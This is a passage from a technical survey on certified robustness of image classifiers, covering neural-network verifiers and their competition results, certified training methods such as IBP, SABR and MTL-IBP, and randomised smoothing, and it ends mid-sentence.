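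All the looseness of a linear relaxation comes from unstable neurons. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at v = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u−l). With l = −1 and u = 1 the gap is 0.5, but with l = −0.1 and u = 3 it is only about 0.1, so a neuron that rarely changes state adds little looseness. These gaps add up through the later layers and widen the bounds on neurons there, so the verifier has to treat some neurons as unstable although they never change state.

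The number of unstable neurons also limits the amount of branching, since only they need splitting. With k of them there are at most 2ᵏ parts, and the verifier usually stops far earlier because most parts are proved safe after a few splits. The number of splits needed depends on how loose the first bound was. Suppose the first bound is −1 and each split raises it by 0.1 in both branches. Ten levels of splitting are then enough, which means about a thousand parts. If the first bound is −4, the verifier needs 40 levels and about a trillion parts, which would take nearly 13 days at a million parts per second.

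The competition's Relusplitter benchmark isolates this effect by using networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. The answer to the robustness question stays the same, but it is harder for verifiers to compute.

### What current verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, combines all of these methods. It optimises linear bounds on a graphics processor, splits neurons or inputs, and adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out combinations of neuron states. It uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. According to the VNN-COMP 2025 report, that year's version added a step that trims already-proven regions from the remaining parts. On networks that prove the stability of a control system, this cut the running time by more than half.

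Kaulen and colleagues note that papers on certified training mostly use MN-BaB or Oval, two other complete verifiers built on branch and bound. MN-BaB tightens its bounds with constraints that link several neurons. Neither tool entered the 2025 or 2026 competition, so the results don't show how either compares with α,β-CROWN.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks, run on a machine with one 24 GB graphics processor. TinyImageNet has 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes. The time limits are averages per case.

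| Benchmark | Network | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons, five inputs | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 at 1/255 | Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, certified training | Seven-layer convolutional | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
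| TinyImageNet | Residual, 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*Reluplex* used the ACAS Xu networks as its test case, and the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, with some cases never finishing. α,β-CROWN now settles most of these cases within three seconds.

Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a case is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all of its cases. Some of them let the attacker change only a single pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The results also depend on how the benchmark's makers chose the cases. For the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, they removed images that simple linear bounds could already prove safe. For the certified-training benchmark, they deliberately drew 18 of the 60 cases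 from images that α,β-CROWN had already failed to resolve within 1,000 seconds. It ran out of time on 5% of the full pool of 60,000 images.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, helps to show what branching adds. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and does no branching. In the main track it proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, and it proved none on the certified-training networks. Part of the difference may be due to SuperSimple running without a graphics processor.

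Vibecheck took second place, scoring 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344 in the main track, and gave no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. On one of the certified-training cases, it found a counterexample in about four seconds, while α,β-CROWN reached no answer.

### Why adversarially trained networks defeat verifiers

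Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss at the single point that PGD finds in each ball. Verifiers depend on the range of each neuron's input over the whole ball, and nothing in the training objective keeps that range from crossing zero. The network can therefore be robust and still have so many unstable neurons that the first bound is far below zero. Branching then needs a very large number of parts to raise the bound above zero.

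Mao and colleagues found that MN-BaB, which had failed on their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, did no better on the much simpler images of MNIST. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a PGD-trained network kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, but MN-BaB certified none of the first ten digits within the time limit. The same architecture trained with IBP reached a certified accuracy of 98.26%. Because the two networks share an architecture and have nearly the same accuracy under attack, the difference must come from the weights. Mao and colleagues also found that more neurons output zero in certifiably trained networks, which fits the explanation based on unstable neurons.

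Adversarially trained networks can be verified if they are small enough. One 2026 benchmark contains two PGD-trained sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons each, and both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 cases with 20 seconds per case. The CIFAR-10 transformers in the table were also partly verifiable. One was trained with PGD alone and the other with PGD plus a very small IBP term, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases, though at a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

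A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of those transformer cases. This result deserves some caution because the benchmark's makers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a false "robust" answer would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten answers elsewhere in the competition that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Faster verifiers will extend these limits, but a modest increase in the number of unstable neurons can cancel a large gain in speed. Researchers who want to certify image classifiers at the usual perturbation budgets therefore mostly train the networks to be easier to verify.

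## Training networks so that they can be certified

Certified training has the same min-max objective as adversarial training, and it too needs a substitute for the worst-case loss. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point that PGD finds, which is never higher than the true maximum. Certified training uses bounds on the network's outputs, like those a verifier computes, to get a figure that is never lower than the true maximum. If L* is the true worst-case loss, then

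$$L_{\mathrm{PGD}} \;\le\; L^{*} \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{ver}}$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that lowering the left-hand side does not guarantee robustness, because L* can stay high while PGD's estimate of it falls. Lowering the right-hand side lowers an upper bound on L*. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight that a small, seemingly robust network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts. An exhaustive search of the same ε-ball found a version that the network classified as a two.

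### The IBP loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends on the class scores only through the margins. Let mᵢ be the correct class's score minus the score of class i. (The literature calls the scores logits and these margins logit differences.) The cross-entropy is then

$$L(m) = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

where y is the correct class. It falls whenever a margin grows. IBP training passes the whole ε-ball through the network as intervals, obtains a lower bound on each margin, and puts those lower bounds into the same formula. No input in the ball can have a higher loss than the result.

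Suppose there are only two classes and the smallest margin in the ball is 0.6, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.44. PGD finds a point where the margin is 0.9, so its estimate of the worst-case loss is 0.34, which is slightly too low. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −1.5, which gives a loss of 1.70, nearly four times the true value.

Gowal and colleagues removed some of this slack with little extra computation by subtracting the scores inside the last layer, before applying the interval rule. Suppose a neuron h in the last hidden layer lies between 1 and 2, and the scores are 3h for frog and 2h for truck. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 3 for frog and at most 4 for truck, so the lower bound on the margin is −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which is at least 1.

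The remaining slack shrinks because training changes the network to suit the bound. Take the example from the previous section, with a weight a added to its second neuron:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$$

For x between −1 and 1, IBP's lower bound is 0.5 − a. At a = 1 the bound is −0.5, so the proof fails. Training on the IBP loss reduces a, and at a = 0.4 the bound is 0.1, so the proof succeeds. The true minimum is 0.5 in both cases, so the network was already robust, and training changed its function only to make the robustness provable. In a real network, many such changes restrict what the network can compute and lower its clean accuracy. Researchers call this over-regularisation.

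Training on the IBP loss alone is unstable, because the intervals of an untrained network are extremely wide. Gowal and colleagues mixed the IBP loss with the ordinary loss, as κ·L(clean) + (1−κ)·L(IBP), and lowered κ from 1 to ½ while ε rose from zero to its target. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the best certified accuracy from 21.78% to 32.04%.

On networks trained with IBP, IBP can certify more inputs than CROWN, which is much tighter on ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with IBP on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. IBP certified 89.32% of the test digits, and CROWN certified 34.74%.

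### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues wanted a tighter bound at the start of training, when IBP is at its worst. Training with linear relaxations throughout was possible, but it could take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training. Their training method, also called CROWN-IBP, averages the CROWN-IBP bound from the previous section with the plain IBP bound:

$$\kappa\,L\big(m(x)\big) + (1-\kappa)\,L\Big((1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\mathrm{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\mathrm{CROWN\text{-}IBP}}\Big)$$

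The underlined terms are lower bounds on the margins. An average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the second loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the usual schedule, β falls from 1 to 0, so training begins with the tighter bound and ends with IBP.

On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP reached 53.97% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 44.12% for IBP. At 8/255 it reached 33.06%, about one percentage point above Gowal and colleagues' figure.

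### Why the loosest bound trains best

Training with tighter bounds often produces lower certified accuracy, so a method can do better by finishing on the looser of its two bounds. This is surprising because a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss, and so should penalise the network less for errors that cannot happen. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) examined the reasons in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Tightness is the same kind of score as in the previous section, here for one ordinarily trained MNIST network. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training.

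| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β fixed at 1 | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | ran out of memory |

hBox uses constant limits for unstable neurons, as IBP does, but tracks the linear layers exactly. It is provably tighter than IBP, so every image that IBP certifies on a given network, hBox certifies too. The weights that IBP training found would therefore score at least 86.8% under hBox. Gradient descent on the hBox loss ended at 83.7%, so it missed weights that would have done better. Jovanović and colleagues prove the general version: with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse.

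They blame two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. Discontinuity arises, for example, in a small network with output ReLU(x+w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only trainable weight. CROWN's lower line for this neuron switches slope at w = 0. At w = −0.01 the line has slope 0 and the lower bound on the output is 1, which is correct. At w = 0.01 the line has slope 1 and the bound drops to 0.01, though the true minimum is still 1. Just below w = 0 the bound's gradient is 0, so it does not reflect the drop. IBP gives the correct bound of 1 on both sides.

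Sensitivity concerns how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN's and DeepZ's bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ, because the slope u/(u−l) of the upper line depends on the weights. The degree of these polynomials grows with every layer. For a network with five layers of weights and 100 neurons in each, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 5.4 billion on the degree. The actual degree may be lower, but functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

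The table fits this account, but it can't isolate a cause because the five relaxations differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues came closer with an experiment that widened IBP's intervals before each ReLU by an amount that jumped up and down as the weights changed. They varied how often it jumped while keeping the looseness roughly the same. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 81.8% with few jumps, 79.0% with 300 times as many, and 57.0% with 1,000 times as many. When the jumps were a hundredth of the size, their frequency made no difference. So discontinuities hurt training if they are large and frequent. No modified version of the tighter relaxations beat IBP, because removing one bad property usually made another worse.

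Balauca and colleagues later tested the explanation by smoothing the loss. They replaced the loss at weights θ with its average over Gaussian noise added to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2 I)}\,L(\theta')$$

The average has no jumps, because a small change in θ shifts the mix of sampled weights only slightly. In the example above, the sudden drop at w = 0 becomes a slope that gradient descent can use. The noise also flattens shallow local minima, though too much noise flattens the useful minimum as well.

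Balauca and colleagues estimated this average in two ways, because it cannot be computed exactly. PGPE compares the loss at pairs of opposite random shifts of the weights and needs no gradients. RGS averages the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. They then certified every network with the complete verifier MN-BaB, so a training method could not look bad only because its own relaxation was a poor verifier.

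With a three-layer network on MNIST at 0.1, IBP beat DeepPoly (the paper's name for CROWN's relaxation) by 91.23% to 90.04% under ordinary training, but DeepPoly beat IBP by 91.53% to 87.02% under PGPE. DeepPoly also did better under PGPE in the three other settings tested. Much of the reversal came from IBP getting worse, because PGPE estimates gradients crudely, but DeepPoly itself improved at small radii. The explanation fits less well at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DeepPoly with PGPE reached 22.19%, below the 25.72% of ordinary IBP training.

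RGS made a five-layer network feasible, and DeepPoly reached 54.91% with it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, against 45.36% for IBP. But DeepPoly without any smoothing already reached 53.16% on that network, nearly eight points above IBP, so the paradox does not always hold. Tight bounds seem to help at small radii but not at large ones. Kaulen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tuned CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, where the best final β was fairly high at 2/255 and close to zero at 8/255. DeepPoly training still takes too much computation for CNN7, the seven-layer network on which researchers usually compare methods, so the leading methods build on IBP.

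### Giving up soundness during training

If the IBP loss is far above the true worst-case loss and the PGD loss is slightly below it, a trainer can aim for a value between the two. Such a loss is unsound because it may still be below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not certify a training image. The final certificate is still valid, because a sound verifier computes its own bounds over the full ε-ball from the finished network's weights, however they were trained. A bad training loss can still reduce the number of images that the verifier certifies.

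SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), applies IBP to a small box inside the ε-ball. It uses a PGD attack to look for the worst point in the ball, then centres a box of radius λε on that point, moving the centre inwards if the box would stick out of the ball. Suppose ε is 2/255, λ is 0.25, and a colour value is 120/255 in the clean image. If PGD moves the value to 122/255, SABR moves the centre back to 121.5/255 and passes the interval from 121/255 to 122/255 through the network. SABR is the same as adversarial training when λ = 0 and the same as IBP when λ = 1.

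Shrinking the box narrows the resulting intervals more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues measured how much each linear layer multiplies the width of an interval, and mostly found factors between 10 and 100. Those factors are the same for small and large boxes, but the effect of a ReLU depends on the size of the box. If a neuron's input interval is centred on −1 and extends 0.5 either way, the neuron stays inactive and its output has zero width. If the interval extends 2 either way, the output ranges from 0 to 1. Trained networks have more inactive neurons than active ones, so the average output width grows faster than the input width.

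On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 62.84% certified accuracy and 79.24% clean accuracy, compared with 52.85% and 66.84% for the best earlier IBP result, according to figures collected in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023). At 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy was only 0.16 percentage points.

Mao and colleagues' method, TAPS, splits the network instead of shrinking the box. IBP passes the full ε-ball through the first layers, which gives a box of possible values at the split. PGD then attacks the remaining layers from inside that box, with a separate attack for each wrong class. The box includes values that no permitted image produces, which leads to overestimating the worst-case loss. The attack may miss the worst point in the box, which leads to underestimating it, so the two errors partly cancel. On a small MNIST network, where an exact solver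 could compute the true worst case, TAPS had the smallest average error of the methods compared.

TAPS has to train the first layers through the attack, but the attack returns a point inside the box, and that point has no ordinary derivative with respect to the box's edges. Mao and colleagues therefore define a substitute. The lower edge receives the full gradient if the point lies on it, and this share falls linearly to zero as the point moves to the middle of the interval. For a box from 0 to 1 and a point at 0.1, the lower edge receives 0.8 of the gradient and the upper edge none. An earlier method, COLT, also attacked inside a box but passed no gradient through the attack, so it could train only the layers after the split, in slow stages.

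The TAPS loss alone is a poor training objective, as the results on MNIST at ε = 0.3 show, so Mao and colleagues multiply it by the IBP loss. The two rows marked with an asterisk cover only part of the test set because verification had a two-day limit.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Average verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
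| TAPS times IBP, TAPS gradient weighted 5 to 1 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| TAPS times IBP, weighted 20 to 1* | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS alone* | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 s |

The network trained with TAPS alone resisted attacks as well as any of the others, but the verifier could rarely prove its robustness. A precise estimate of the worst-case loss rewards robustness but not the narrow intervals that the verifier also needs. STAPS, which combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes, reached 22.16% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet at 1/255, against 20.46% for SABR.

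### A weighted sum of the two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether all this machinery was necessary. Their MTL-IBP simply adds the two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTL\text{-}IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

With the two-class figures from above, 0.34 for PGD and 1.70 for IBP, α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.35, below the true 0.44, and α = 0.5 gives 1.02, far above it. On CIFAR-10, the best trade-offs came with α around 0.5 at 8/255 and between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255. So a weight of under 1% on the IBP loss can turn a network that verifiers can hardly certify into one with over 60% certified accuracy. Such a small weight is enough because the IBP loss is very large for a network that was not trained to reduce it.

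De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single setting moves it continuously and steadily from the PGD loss to the IBP loss. MTL-IBP and SABR are both expressive. De Palma and colleagues also tried averaging the margins inside the loss (CC-IBP) and averaging the logarithms of the losses (Exp-IBP). After careful tuning, all four methods performed about equally well, and on TinyImageNet they all clearly beat earlier published results, with MTL-IBP reaching 26.09% certified accuracy, four percentage points more than STAPS. How a method combines the two losses seems to matter less than how well the balance between them is tuned.

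Their results also count against an assumption behind SABR and TAPS, that the best loss is the one closest to the true worst case. On CIFAR-10 images held out from training, they compared each loss with an upper bound on the worst case that a branch-and-bound verifier had tightened for 15 seconds per wrong class. The setting with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss was often not the one whose loss was closest to this bound. At 2/255 the best settings gave losses above the bound, and so above the true worst case. At 8/255 they gave losses below it, which is weaker evidence because the bound may be well above the true worst case at the larger radius.

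### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keeps the weighted sum and replaces the PGD part. It first trains a teacher network with ordinary PGD training. A student of the same architecture then trains on

$$L_{\mathrm{AD\text{-}CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

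P denotes the class probabilities a network computes from its scores, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student receives the attacked image and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the clean one. The certificate depends only on the student, so it does not matter that the teacher is not verifiable.

Melis and colleagues prove that this first term produces the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. An ordinary label assigns 100% to the correct class, such as frog, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. If the teacher instead gives 90% to frog and 10% to truck, the term is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. They suggest that this makes the objective smoother, though the IBP term still uses ordinary labels and so still favours ever larger margins.

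AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. Its lead over the best earlier ReLU network is 0.3 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which is less than the sampling error on 10,000 test images. The closest competing method, CC-DIST, matches the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. When Melis and colleagues trained both with AD-CERT's settings, CC-DIST had 1.69 points more clean accuracy on average but 3.52 points less certified accuracy. These settings may not suit CC-DIST, because its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80% in their rerun, compared with the published 64.60%.

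### Kaulen and colleagues' comparison of the whole trade-off

All these methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as λ in SABR or α in MTL-IBP. Most papers report one configuration per method, often without explaining how it was chosen. If one method scores 79% clean and 64% certified accuracy, and another scores 81% and 62%, neither is better on both measures, and each might match the other with a different setting. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the methods' Pareto fronts. A configuration is on a method's front if no other configuration of that method improves one accuracy without worsening the other.

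The study tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on CNN7, using CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255. It used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. Each benchmark had three searches of 100 trials, each with a different random seed. The searches covered nearly every training setting, including the learning rate, the length of the training phases, κ, β, λ, α, the strength of the attack and the size of ε during training.

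Complete verification of every trial would have taken too much computation, so the search scored certified accuracy with the quick bounds IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN only on the configurations on the resulting Pareto front, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. If the front had more than five configurations, they grouped those with nearly identical scores and verified one from each group.

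The fronts beat almost all earlier results for the same methods, which suggests that the methods were poorly tuned in the original papers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gained more than a point in both clean and certified accuracy over the best published figures, and CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both. IBP and CROWN-IBP improved partly by giving more weight to the ordinary loss through the κ transition, which later papers had dropped as unnecessary.

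At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP appear on the combined front of all four methods. SABR is better for high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy, though its lead on CIFAR-10 is small. Neither is best overall, and papers that compare only one configuration of each can make either look better.

At 8/255 all four methods contribute to the combined front, and the differences between them are modest. IBP and CROWN-IBP are ahead where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at this radius has stalled, with only marginal gains since the first IBP training. Published scores are consistent with this, as certified accuracy rose from 32.04% in 2018 to only 35.84% with AD-CERT, which was not part of their comparison. Plain IBP reached 35.28% in the *CTBENCH* experiments with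 better tuning and initialisation, so most of the rise did not need a new loss. SortNet, an architecture designed to limit how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.39% at this radius.

The settings De Palma and colleagues found best suggest a reason for the stall. Mixed losses are useful when a strong verifier can make up for the wider intervals they leave. At 8/255, branch and bound helps much less, so the best α is large and training moves back towards plain IBP.

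Verification also takes a large share of the compute. The networks on the CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255 needed 1,311 hours of verification for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the fronts stayed the same. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should design training methods that produce quickly verifiable networks, rather than run verifiers ever longer to certify a few more images.

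Kaulen and colleagues also examined the effect of tuning settings on the test set and then reporting accuracy on that same set, a practice that affects nearly all the scores in this field. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge doing this to make their figures comparable with earlier ones, and Kaulen and colleagues did it in their main experiments. Kaulen and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning, and used the test set only for the final scores. The new fronts were worse in every case. Some of the loss may come from having fewer training images, but Kaulen and colleagues take it as evidence that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. The proofs on the test images are still valid, but the accuracies are too high as forecasts for new images because researchers chose the configurations that did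 best on the test set.

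## Certificates from averaging over random noise

A verifier tracks a perturbation through every layer of a network, so the methods described so far work best on small networks or on networks trained to suit them. Randomised smoothing needs no access to the layers. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image, takes a majority vote, and computes a certified radius from the size of the majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

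### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The method starts from any classifier f, which researchers call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ArgMax}_{c}\;\Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η shifts every colour value independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose f labels at least a share p of the noisy copies "frog", and p is above one half. Then g answers "frog" for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

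$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of normally distributed values lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

The full theorem also uses the runner-up's share of the vote, and gives a larger radius if the remaining votes are spread over several classes. The short formula assumes that they all go to one class. This shrinks the radius only a little, because one runner-up usually gets most of them, as Cohen and colleagues found.

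The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. But the certificate applies only to g, and smoothing makes f itself no harder to attack. Getting the guarantee therefore requires running the vote for every prediction.

### Why the guarantee holds

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The base classifier stays the same, and the shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, while the certified radius in the example is 0.64.

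The proof finds the worst base classifier f consistent with what we know, which is only that f labels 90% of the original cloud "frog". To make "frog" as rare as possible on the shifted cloud, the worst f gives other labels to the points where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original, which are those farthest in the direction of δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, proves that no other arrangement makes "frog" rarer. The worst f therefore has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, 1.28σ from the image.

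Shifting the cloud moves its centre towards this boundary by the length of δ, so the share of "frog" votes falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.32 leaves at least 74% of the votes for "frog", and one of length 0.64 leaves at least 50%, where the guarantee ends. These are lower bounds, so a real network may keep more of the votes.

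The radius is also the largest that the vote share alone can justify, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same vote share and changes its answer just beyond R. For a particular network, the true radius can still be much larger. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f answers "truck" between −0.66 and 0.66 and "frog" everywhere else. At x = 0, "frog" gets 51% of the votes, which certifies a radius of only 0.025. But "truck" gets its largest vote share at x = 0, so "frog" wins everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

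### Sampling the vote

Nobody can compute the exact vote share for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute p, a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true vote share. The chance that p is above the true share is at most α = 0.001.
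4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "frog", p is about 0.900 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.64. The second step needs new copies because a class's share tends to be overestimated in the sample used to choose it. If the first step picks the wrong class, the bound for that class will almost always be below one half, and the procedure then abstains instead of issuing a false certificate.

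The number of copies, n, limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the bound is only α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies that is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. The limit is 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 1.5σ for 100. A user who needs only a small radius can therefore save a lot of compute by using fewer copies.

Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without certifying a radius needs far fewer copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image and gave the correct label for 65% of images, compared with 69% for 10,000 copies. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the winning class's lead was not statistically significant.

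An attacker can also exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can leave the winning class with barely more than half the votes. The ideal classifier g still gives the same answer, as certified, but a vote over a finite sample will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

### More noise, larger radii, lower accuracy

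A larger σ scales up the radius, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this on the full CIFAR-10 test set with a 110-layer network. The table gives certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii, and the radius 0 column shows the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy.

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
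| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, however confident the network is. Papers usually report the best σ for each radius, so the figures in one row of a published table often come from different classifiers.

The base network also has to classify noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't include any. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 63.4% with noise in training and 8.4% without. The second figure is below chance because abstentions count as errors.

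As with other certificates, certified accuracy depends on the test images. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), a run of plain smoothing at σ = 0.25 certified 39.17% of the CIFAR-10 test set at radius 0.5. The same classifier certified 23.95% of CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 images collected to resemble the original.

### Why smoothing suits ℓ2 budgets

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d, where d is the number of colour values in the image. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so a radius of 0.64 covers about 2.9/255. For ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so the same radius covers only 0.4/255, a tenth of the usual budget.

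A better proof based on the same vote shares can't improve this conversion. Cohen and colleagues show that, for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with those vote shares gives a smoothed classifier that changes its answer. Once the ℓ∞ ball's radius exceeds R/√d, its corners lie outside the ℓ2 ball, so the vote shares can't rule out a change there.

Adding more noise is one way to try to reach the larger budgets. High-resolution images tolerate more of it, because averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter while leaving the main shapes visible. In principle, σ could therefore grow with √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant. In practice, that much noise makes the classifier too inaccurate. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, or about three times σ at σ = 2. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and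 colleagues, 2025) reports 26.8% certified accuracy at radius 0 for a strong smoothed classifier at that noise level, measured on 250 ImageNet images. Its certified accuracy at 6.1 can't be higher than that and is probably much lower.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Training a classifier on noisy images takes a lot of compute and has to be repeated for each σ. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of an existing one and treating the pair as the base classifier f. The theorem still applies because it assumes nothing about f. A poor denoiser lowers the vote share, and so the radius, but can't make the certificate false.

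The original denoisers were networks trained for this purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model trains on images of the form

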